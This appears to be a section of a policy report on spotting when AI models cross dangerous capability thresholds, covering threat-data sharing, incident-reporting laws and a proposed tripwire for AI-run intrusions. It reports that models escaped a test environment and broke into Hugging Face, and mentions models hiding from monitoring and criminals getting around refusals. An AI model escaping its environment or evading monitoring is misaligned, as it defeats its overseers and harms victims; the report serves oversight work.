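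Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected when *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* removed persuasion in 2025. He thought its inclusion had been one of the best features of the original framework. His objection has force because monitoring can't start until people are using the model, which is too late to justify delaying a release. Monitoring also looks for accounts that break the rules, and there might be none to find if a popular chatbot gradually shifted the opinions of millions of ordinary users. Tests before release would be a better way to look for that effect, even if they reveal little about organised campaigns.

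### Visibility by threshold

The ratings below are rough judgements, given the evidence so far, of how likely each source is to reveal that a model has crossed a threshold. "Good" means a crossing would probably leave recognisable signs in that source, "partial" means it might, and "poor" means it probably would not.

| Threshold | Forums and markets | AI companies' misuse records | Intrusions and police reports | Other places to look |
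|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: uplift to small groups | Partial: sellers advertise, but often falsely | Good: requests reveal the model's help, unless attackers use open-weight models | Partial: victims notice attacks more often than AI | Partial: researchers can count exposed attack tools, but not what users achieve |
| Cyber: zero-days in hardened systems | Poor: state services have no need to advertise | Partial: some states use commercial models, others can run their own | Partial: victims may find the exploit without learning who or what found the flaw | Partial: accidents during testing can reveal unreleased models |
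| Biology: novices making known weapons | Poor: there is almost no trade to watch | Partial: novices may ask openly, but can use other models | Poor: the first case could be the attack | Partial: DNA orders help if the supplier screens them |
| Biology: new weapons by expert teams | Poor: state programmes have their own staff and suppliers | Partial: Anthropic found research of concern, but could not establish intent | Poor: an outbreak may look natural | Poor: institutes may already have the materials |
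| Automated AI research | Poor: criminals have little use for it | Poor: the first users are the company's own staff | Poor: it need not cause any incident | Poor for outsiders: the best evidence is in internal records |
| Loss of control | Poor: no criminal need be involved | Poor: these records cover customers, not internal tests | Partial: a victim may notice an escape, but not its source | Partial: training logs help until models learn to hide |
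| Manipulation | Partial: some operators sell their services openly | Good for organised campaigns: investigators can link many accounts | Poor: victims may not know that anyone has influenced them | Partial: social media companies can see the audience |

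## Who shares threat data with whom

The reseller in Anthropic's chikungunya case sent whatever Claude refused to a competitor's model. Anthropic could see the refused requests and the competitor could see its own model's answers, but neither could follow the whole project alone. For many of the gaps in AI companies' records, someone else holds the missing information but has no duty to share it, or worries about the legal risk of doing so.

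Sharing can help a lot even if each company is bad at spotting misuse. Suppose a group opens accounts at four AI companies, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it. Working alone, each company bans the group 30% of the time. If they warn each other, all four can ban it whenever at least one of them notices, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

This assumes that the companies' chances are independent and that all four can recognise the group from the warning. A warning that listed only email addresses and internet connections would fail if the group used new ones at each company. A description of the group's methods would be more useful, but takes longer to write. Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If each company wrongly suspects 1% of legitimate security researchers, about 4% of them could lose access to all four companies' models.

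| Flow | What passes | Speed | Terms | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company to AI company | Jailbreaks, technical traces, concerning capabilities | Mostly unknown | Voluntary and confidential | Most conversations, commercial secrets |
| AI company to government | Tips about groups, software flaws, models to test, reports of severe incidents | Hours to weeks | Mostly voluntary | Most ordinary misuse |
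| Police to companies and the public | Alerts about tools and methods | At least two months after the first attacks, for ARTEX | At the police's discretion | Details of open investigations |
| Security firm to the public | Case accounts, technical traces, counts | Days to months | Free summaries, with more detail for customers | Victims' names, most raw data |
| Researcher to researcher | Copies of forum posts | Months | Data-sharing agreements | Private channels |

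### AI companies warning each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main formal arrangement for sharing threat data between AI companies. In March 2025, its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary sharing agreement. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement covers information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

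"Threats" here refers narrowly to people trying to get unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, so a gang that uses a model to rob somebody else does not clearly qualify. A member could still share the jailbreak the gang used, or evidence that the model had a dangerous hacking ability. But the agreement has no category for routine figures on misuse, such as how many accounts each company bans and for what. Researchers would need those figures to follow a trend across the industry.

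Members may use what they receive only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. These include improving safeguards, designing evaluations and informing internal governance. A company could therefore probably consider a competitor's warning when deciding whether its own model had crossed a capability threshold.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Under their information-sharing agreement, they had also developed guidance and test data for prompts that could help either a defender or an attacker. The Forum credits the sharing with concrete improvements at member companies, but its updates contain no examples, counts or response times, so outsiders can't tell how quickly warnings usually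 arrive.

The Forum has no Chinese members, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. It plans to try sharing threat data with other leading AI companies and is exploring how to share it with governments. Trust may be a problem, since Anthropic has accused two of the obvious candidates, Alibaba and Z.ai, of copying its models.

Companies also warn each other informally. WhatsApp tipped off OpenAI about the Cambodian scam network, and Anthropic alerted other AI companies to the reseller in the chikungunya case. Such tips can be quick and specific, but they depend on someone at one company knowing whom to contact at the other.

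### Legal protection for sharing in the United States

When a US company gives threat data to a competitor or the government, its customers might sue, a regulator might use the data against the company, and competition authorities might object to rivals exchanging information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. According to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), the Act protects companies from liability and antitrust claims, exempts the data they share from public-records requests, and restricts how regulators can use it.

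The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods and let it lapse in between. One renewal ran to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

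Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to renew the information sharing law for ten years as part of the annual defence bill. They argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so defenders need to share information faster. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the renewal is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate's.

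The main obstacle to a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants any long renewal to include a provision on free speech. His complaint is about past work at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (which shares the initials CISA with the law) and has little to do with threat data.

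Even if renewed permanently, the law would protect the sharing of technical traces better than the sharing of evidence most relevant to a capability threshold. It covers information about cyber threats, such as an attacker's internet address or a method for getting past a security control. An AI company's record of a scientist asking for help with a dangerous virus would not normally qualify. A general finding that a model substantially helps novice hackers probably would not qualify either, unless the company tied it to a particular threat.

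### A planned sharing centre and a working clearinghouse

Many US industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where companies pool warnings about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned this to the Department of Homeland Security, the government's AI testing centre CAISI and the White House's cyber office.

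In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use existing centres. These centres have members who know each other and procedures that work. However, they are used to warning companies about attacks on the companies' own networks, and a bank's security team may have little use for a report on how people are jailbreaking a model.

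In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI. It describes voluntary ways for companies to report incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, and explains what the agency does with the reports (CISA, 2025). The playbook is mainly about making AI systems more resilient, so it does not clearly cover a theft in which AI was only a tool.

Homeland Security has also set up ANCHOR-CI, a council where officials and critical infrastructure operators can discuss threats. It replaces a council that gave participants liability protection. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter omits this protection, which executives had relied on to speak candidly about incidents.

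The government has moved faster on software flaws. A June 2026 executive order created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the administration launched on July 14. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the agencies behind it include the Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and CISA. Gold Eagle collects vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems and others have found, checks them, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the patches. The White House (2026) announced at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports.

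Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but does not order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts whom Geller (2026) interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought that the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

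Gold Eagle's records could be more useful than its patches for assessing capability thresholds. If its reports included which model found each flaw, how hard the target was and how much a person helped, the clearinghouse could track what models can do to real software. But the results would come from defenders and wouldn't show whether criminals can do the same.

AI companies also give models to government testers. CAISI leads an interagency taskforce that, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, includes experts from defence, energy, homeland security, health research and intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading models. These institutes mostly send back test results. They would be well placed to compare tests with evidence of misuse, because they have the technical staff and do not compete with the companies, but they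 would need regular access to the companies' misuse records.

### What police, security firms and researchers pass on

Police have victims' reports, seized computers and sometimes the suspects, but they release little while a case is open. The FBI's ARTEX alert warned potential victims about a tool without disclosing who was under investigation. An AI company might learn more from the prompts on a seized laptop, which could show exactly how someone got past the company's safeguards. Police may be unable to hand over those prompts before a trial.

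Information also moves slowly from companies to the police. When Hugging Face reported its July 2026 break-in, the police had the victim's evidence but not OpenAI's. The case was solved because OpenAI came forward. US law restricts what communications providers can volunteer to the government about their users, except in emergencies that threaten life. How these rules apply to chatbots is not entirely settled.

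Security firms publish accounts of cases, often with traces that defenders can search for. Many sell the underlying data or faster warnings, so the public gets the conclusions but less of the evidence than paying customers. Shadowserver, by contrast, sends its scan results free to network owners and national response teams, usually every day.

Anthropic has tried a compromise between publishing single cases and releasing raw records. Guru and colleagues classified the 832 banned accounts using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which the security industry uses. Verizon could therefore compare Anthropic's figures with its own evidence in its annual breach report without seeing anyone's conversations.

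A common vocabulary also limits what people can share. A company that received only a list of GTG-1002's techniques would have missed the software that made the group dangerous, because the catalogue has no category for it. The figures also come out only once a year, which is often enough for studying trends but much too slow for a warning.

Academic researchers depend on a few collections of forum posts. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares its collection, CrimeBB, with academics who sign a data-sharing agreement, so teams can check each other's work on the same data. Other teams get their data from a security company, as Dupont and colleagues did, or collect their own. Getting an agreement takes time, a company can withdraw its data, and a new collection may be hard to compare with older ones.

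The resulting papers are slow to appear. The threads Dupont and colleagues studied ended in July 2025, and their study came out in 2026. AI companies could get fresher results by paying a university team to run the same analysis every month and report to them privately. The researchers would need to be free to publish later, because otherwise outsiders would have no more reason to trust their results than the company's own.

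### What AI companies have to report

The data sharing described so far is voluntary or nearly so, but California, New York and the European Union have rules on when AI developers must report serious incidents.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The full text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

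- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

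A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An AI model must also play one of a few roles in the incident, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight.

The reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the state can share them with the federal government and other agencies. Members of the public can also submit reports.

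New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text from the New York State Senate lists four kinds of incident, which are close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, much shorter than California's, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

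The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It is counted from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to the harm. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act itself requires even non-signatories to report serious incidents without undue delay.

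### Testing the rules on a data theft

Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used AI agents to steal data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider. The theft is a useful test case, and we assume here that nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion and nobody accessed the model's weights.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must the AI company report the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
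| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same four | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant | Probably, within 5 days |

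The theft does not come close to meeting the criteria in either state law. Nobody died or was injured, the developer did not lose control of the model in the sense the laws intend, and the model did not deceive its developer (the criminals deceived the model). Even if the damage had passed $1 billion, the company could argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight because the criminals were supervising their agents.

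The answer under the EU Code is less certain. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches in which the model was directly or indirectly involved, and explicitly mentions cyberattacks. A theft affecting 200 organisations seems to qualify. But a company might argue that this theft was not serious enough, or that the clause is mainly about breaches of the company's own security, since the other example is the theft of model weights.

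Under EU data protection law, a company that suffers a breach of personal data must also generally notify a regulator within 72 hours. It does not have to find out whether the thieves used AI, so the regulator may never learn that a model was involved.

The state laws therefore mostly don't cover misuse short of catastrophe, while the EU Code covers some of it. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 would probably not have triggered a report in California. If Anthropic had judged the intrusions serious enough when it first detected them, the EU deadline would have required an initial report halfway through its ten-day investigation. That report would have been bound to contain errors, but officials would have had it almost two months before the public learned of the campaign.

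California's law is aimed at catastrophes, so it may not cover one of the clearest warnings of 2026, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The models escaped their test environment, but no one was hurt. It is debatable whether they "deceived" OpenAI and whether this happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, since the test was meant to measure hacking, not escape.

Every year, California's emergency office has to publish an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A very low number of incidents would be reassuring about catastrophes but almost no evidence about criminal misuse, because developers don't have to report most criminal misuse.

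### The 2024 plan for a capability clearinghouse

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a five-step system that would start earlier, when someone discovers a capability. They call a capability "dual-use" if it could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders.

1. A finder discovers that a model has such a capability. Finders include the developer's staff, government testers, hired red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and independent researchers.
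2. The finder reports it privately to a coordinator in the US government. Leading developers would have to do this by law, and others could do it voluntarily.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies that can do something about that kind of risk.
4. The defenders check the finding and respond. The developer might restrict access, while a government agency might help vulnerable organisations prepare.
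5. The capability becomes public, ideally after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

The idea is based on how security researchers handle software flaws, which is to tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair. The analogy is imperfect because a flaw usually has one maker who can fix it, while a capability can't be patched. Restricting one model doesn't stop another developer from reaching the same level a few months later, so the clearinghouse would mainly gain time.

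*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) is a shorter memo by some of the same researchers. It suggested housing the coordinator in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was already receiving some reports from AI developers. The proposed budget was $8 million a year for 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. A separate working group would respond to each type of risk, with the Energy Department leading the one on nuclear weapons, for example.

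The budget suits a small number of laboratory findings, but it would not cover every case of misuse if companies reported them all. The 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study would nearly fill the office's annual capacity. Kraprayoon and colleagues did not intend companies to report every case. They considered information about attackers important but separate, and suggested handling it through bodies like the ISACs. Their clearinghouse would issue warnings based on what testers find, so evidence from police or forums would need another channel.

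Little of the plan exists in its original form.

| Part of the proposal | Nearest equivalent by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A government coordinator for capability reports | Gold Eagle, for software flaws only |
| A legal duty to report dangerous capabilities | The federal requirement went in January 2025; California requires large developers to submit summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models they use internally |
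| Lead agencies for each type of risk | CAISI's interagency taskforce, mainly for research and testing |
| More government testing | CAISI |
| A common language for reports | The Frontier Model Forum's three categories, for its members |
| Capability sharing between companies | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement |

The biggest setback came when President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that required developers to report their safety tests. Kraprayoon and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested fallbacks, such as voluntary contracts between companies and agencies or an independent coordinator outside government.

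Part of the proposal came close to happening, though without the coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that finds a powerful hacking ability before release and works with the government to use it for defence first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed a similar plan with Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Anthropic decided who got early access, and another company with a similar model could have chosen differently or told nobody.

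### Obstacles and proposed answers

Sharing threat data raises privacy problems because the most informative evidence is often a person's conversation with a model. An innocent researcher could end up on a list that several companies and the police can read, with no easy way to get off it. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing technical traces and descriptions of methods, and including conversations only in serious cases. This protects users but removes much of the evidence on uplift, since the recipient cannot see what the user was unable to do alone.

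Competition law complicates sharing because the companies with the most to share are rivals. The Frontier Model Forum uses a narrow agreement, vetted by lawyers, that limits how shared information can be used. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested a legal safe harbour for safety information, or a letter from the Federal Trade Commission promising not to take action. Regulators are unlikely to worry much about companies sharing a jailbreak, but an agreement between rivals to delay their models in response to a shared warning would look more like a cartel, even with good intentions. If a safe harbour covered sharing evidence but not responding to it jointly, companies would be better informed but still reluctant to act together.

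Companies also fear that what they share will count against them, since a warning to a competitor could reveal a weakness that regulators then ask about. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, so that taking part in one does not trigger duties under the other. This would probably make warnings more candid, but it could also let companies keep embarrassing information in a private channel that no regulator sees. The Forum has an interest in recommending this because those companies support it.

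Secrecy is sometimes justified, because an early announcement can warn suspects or expose a victim, and a detailed description of a dangerous capability can help the next attacker. One answer is to give different people different amounts of detail. Investigators could send technical traces to affected companies at once and share the method with other AI companies within days, so that these companies could start defending themselves before the public report. They could then publish the full case after the arrests or repairs.

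Commercial interest is the hardest barrier to remove. Security firms sell warnings, and AI companies have customers and investors who may not like to read about misuse. Reporting laws help because every company has to disclose the same things, so the candid ones don't look worse than the rest. But the laws have to define precisely what companies must report. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions encourage companies to report too much to avoid liability, and cite the volume of reports that has strained the US tip line for child abuse material. A recipient with too few staff could then fail to read a crucial report in time.

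## Turning signals into a tripwire

Someone who receives a warning has to decide how much to believe it and what to do about it. Both decisions are harder when the evidence is incomplete and acting would delay a product. A company can settle much of this by setting a tripwire before anyone knows which model it will affect. The tripwire specifies an observation and what the company will do in response.

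### How much to believe an alarm

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has crossed a threshold once an indicator has raised an alarm. It needs the indicator's sensitivity, its false alarm rate, and the prior, which is the probability before the alarm:

P(crossed, given an alarm) = (prior × sensitivity) ÷ [(prior × sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × false alarm rate]

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is 10%, the sensitivity 60% and the false alarm rate 10%. In 1,000 such situations, the model would have crossed the threshold in 100, and the indicator would raise an alarm in 60 of those 100. It would also raise a false alarm in 90 of the other 900. So 60 of the 150 alarms would be right, and one alarm raises the probability from 10% to 40%.

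The effect of further alarms is easier to calculate using odds. Each alarm multiplies the odds by the ratio of the sensitivity to the false alarm rate, and that ratio is 6 here. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9 after one alarm and to 36:9, a probability of 80%, after a second, independent alarm.

Silence also changes the odds, multiplying them by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate). Here that is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%. If the sensitivity equals the false alarm rate, both multipliers are 1, and neither an alarm nor silence changes the probability. Outside indicators for biological weapons may be close to this. With a sensitivity of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%, silence would lower a 10% prior only to 9.6%, although an alarm would still raise it to 36%. It would make sense to investigate such an alarm, but not to be reassured by a year without one.

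Whether 40% is enough to act on depends on the costs. If an unnecessary restriction costs C, and failing to restrict a dangerous model costs L, the company should act when the probability exceeds

C ÷ (C + L)

If missing a real danger is four times as bad as a needless restriction, the company should act when the probability of danger is above 20%, and one alarm is enough. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which takes two alarms. Repeating a test takes little effort and is reasonable after a single alarm, but withdrawing a product that millions of people use probably isn't.

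Nobody knows how sensitive any of these indicators is, because there have been so few crossings to learn from. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for comparing rules and catching overconfidence than for calculating a probability worth publishing.

### Repeated stories and changing detectors

Google's November 2026 report on exploit_agent reached most readers through news articles. Journalists would have covered the report whether or not any model had crossed a threshold, so their articles add no evidence to it, and the probability stays at 40%. Someone who treated five articles as five independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 6 five times and wrongly arrive at 99.9%.

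A second security firm that examines the same malware is a better check, but both firms may make the same mistake, such as inferring AI use from tidy comments in the code. Suppose the second firm agrees with the first 90% of the time when the model has crossed the threshold and 60% when it hasn't. Its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 50%, not 80%. Alarms are closest to independent when different investigators have studied different attacks using different kinds of evidence. That standard is demanding, since only 57 of the 289 incidents in Miessler's database have even two independent publishers.

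Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If an indicator has a 10% false alarm rate each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

A rising count may also reflect better detection, as with Anthropic's banned accounts. Suppose attackers carry out 50 AI-run intrusions a quarter, and would carry out 100 if a model crossed the threshold. An investigator catches 10% of them, and an alarm goes off when the investigator catches ten in a quarter. At the current rate, the investigator would catch five on average, and chance would set off the alarm in about 3% of quarters. If attacks doubled, it would go off in 54%. An alarm would therefore raise a 10% prior probability that a model had crossed the threshold to about 65%.

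Now suppose the investigator hires more staff and catches 20%. The average is then ten cases even if the attackers haven't changed, so the false alarm rate jumps to 54%. Sensitivity also rises, to more than 99%, but an alarm now raises the prior to only 17%. Anyone who didn't know about the new staff would still put the probability at 65%. One remedy is to keep an old set of detectors running unchanged to count cases, and to use newer ones alongside it to catch people.

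### What the safety frameworks do with outside evidence

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows for the use of outside evidence in several ways. It lists threat intelligence after release as one method for assessing whether a model needs more safeguards. Staff may also learn of a possible incident from the press, a regulator or activity outside OpenAI's own platforms. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can be grounds for updating the model's published risk assessment. But the framework sets no level of misuse at which someone must restrict a model, and the strongest requirement is to revise a document.

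The Frontier Governance Framework has a natural place for a tripwire. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. The framework gives no examples of such conditions, but a confirmed automated intrusion could be one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. An internal Safety Advisory Group can handle an urgent risk on a fast track, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive or an appointee makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

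The same document contains one tripwire, though it concerns AI self-improvement rather than crime. Self-improvement counts as Critical if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator". If the threshold is met, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. So the company has committed to act on an observed outcome instead of a test score, at least where the observation comes from its own research.

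OpenAI is revising its safety rules, a plan Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. No finished version seems to have appeared by early December.

Anthropic uses threat intelligence to assess jailbreaks, so it is a check on safeguards rather than on model capabilities. Its policy also requires extra risk analyses between the regular ones, but only when a new public model is significantly more capable or an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A wave of attacks using an existing model would not trigger an extra analysis. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy had cyber operations under "active assessment",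 and that the February 2026 rewrite removed the references without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may now think cyber risks are unlikely to be catastrophic.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to letting outside evidence trigger a formal process. It defines "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level and may draw on test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information". When a model reaches a threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the response may include updating the threshold. The framework doesn't specify the threshold levels.

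Google DeepMind also allows outside evidence to justify weaker safeguards. When judging whether safeguards are sufficient, it may consider how often people have tried to misuse models with similar abilities, and relax protection if the number is low. That is reasonable if the company would have noticed most attempts, but a low count is almost no evidence that attempts are rare when most go undetected.

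None of these frameworks lists a real-world observation about criminals, or anyone else outside the company, that would by itself require the company to act. Companies can still choose to act on one. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately paused running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later paused part of its training for two weeks, citing both the breach and Astra's test results. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September the company also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems. These actions were substantial, but OpenAI chose them after the event, and a company under more commercial pressure could have done less.

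### Europe's warning system for new drugs

Chemists keep altering known drugs to get around the law, so the European Union has run a staged warning system for new recreational drugs since 1997. The EU Drugs Agency, working with Europol, collects reports of new substances from national networks of laboratories, police, customs and health services. It can send an alert as soon as a dangerous substance turns up.

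If the reports suggest a wider threat, rules adopted in 2017 give the agency five weeks to write an initial report. The European Commission then has two weeks to request a full risk assessment, which can take another six weeks. If the Commission decides to control the substance throughout the EU, national governments have up to six months to change their laws.

An AI tripwire could copy much of this. A weak signal is enough for an alert, which imposes little burden, while a ban requires a formal assessment. Deadlines keep difficult cases from stalling. The agency that assesses the evidence does not make the final decision, and neither it nor the Commission sells the drugs. An AI company, by contrast, collects the evidence, judges it, decides what to do and earns money from the model.

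The drug system's big advantage is that a laboratory can identify the molecule in a seized powder. No equivalent test shows that a model planned an intrusion, so an AI tripwire needs stricter rules about evidence.

The formal process would also be far too slow, because assessment takes thirteen weeks and lawmaking another six months. If AI cyber capabilities double every four months, as the UK government estimates, the best models would improve almost fivefold in those roughly nine months. The system also usually detects a substance only after people have taken it and some have fallen ill. Europe can tolerate that because a new drug has few victims at first. The same is true of most cyberattacks, but it might not be true of an engineered virus.

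### A tripwire for automated intrusion

A usable tripwire needs an indicator, a source, a threshold, a rule for confirmation, a deadline, a responsible person, an action and a condition for standing down. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for internal alerts already has several of these. Its most useful feature is that uncertainty leads by default to a pause rather than more discussion.

The following design applies the same idea to attacks in the outside world. It is meant to detect roughly what OpenAI's Tier 2 describes.

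| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | An AI system breaks into an organisation without permission and carries out at least one later step, such as stealing data, while people do no more than choose targets and approve major steps |
| Source | The company's own records, and cases from other AI companies, victims, security firms and governments. Forum posts and advertisements don't count |
| Level | Stage 1: one case with a confirmed victim. Stage 2: a second, unrelated case within 12 months, from a different investigator |
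| Confirmation | Direct evidence of what the AI did, such as prompts, model logs or recovered agent software. Speed and coding style are not enough |
| Deadline | 14 days to search the company's records and decide. If the search is unfinished, the Stage 1 action starts anyway |
| Responsible person | A named safety officer, who can order the action alone. The chief executive can overrule the order only in writing, with a copy to the board |
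| Action | Stage 1: within 30 days, repeat the cyber tests using software like the attackers', and release nothing more capable until this is done. Stage 2: treat the model involved, and any of the company's models that score at least as well on cyber tests, as over the threshold, and limit their hacking abilities to verified users |
| Standing down | Stage 1: the tests show that the models cannot do what the case suggested, or the company has added safeguards for it. Stage 2: outside testers who know the attackers' methods can no longer get the same help |

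The two stages exist because no single rule is both sensitive and reliable. With two independent indicators and the illustrative figures used earlier, a company that acts when either goes off will catch 84% of crossings, with a false alarm rate of 19%. If it waits for both, the false alarm rate falls to 1%, but it will catch only 36% of crossings. It therefore makes sense to tie a minor action to the first alarm and a major one to the second.

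Fourteen days is slightly longer than the ten Anthropic took to work out the extent of the GTG-1002 campaign. The safety officer could be the Responsible Scaling Officer that Anthropic's policy already requires, although that officer currently makes the main decisions jointly with the chief executive.

The action a tripwire triggers has to be specific, as Astra's case shows. The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out that rating in August, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Many readers of the framework would have expected a complete stop, though the rating was not yet final and the partial pause may well have been sensible.

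The conditions for standing down deliberately leave out a quiet period. Restricting a model should reduce attacks that use it, so a lack of attacks doesn't show that the restriction is no longer needed. OpenAI used a better condition for its largest training run, which stayed on hold after the two-week pause. OpenAI says it restarted the run on August 28, after the new safety and security requirements were in place.

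### Running it against 2025 and 2026

| Case | Does it meet the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion at 17 or more organisations, August 2025 | Doubtful: Claude helped to break in, but a person seems to have directed much of the work | None |
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Yes: Anthropic had the prompts and confirmed several intrusions | Stage 1 |
| Google's suspected AI-made zero-day, May 2026 | No: Google inferred AI use from the code, and there was no confirmed victim | None |
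| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes: both the victim and OpenAI had records | Stage 2 |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, September 2026 | Yes: Anthropic could see agents doing nearly all the work | Stage 2 already reached |
| Exploit_agent, November 2026 | Probably: Google recovered the software, though some of the stolen data may have come from other methods | Stage 2 already reached |
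| Internet service provider, December 2026 | Not yet: Microsoft tied the intruders to an AI tool but could not show which steps the AI took | Under review |

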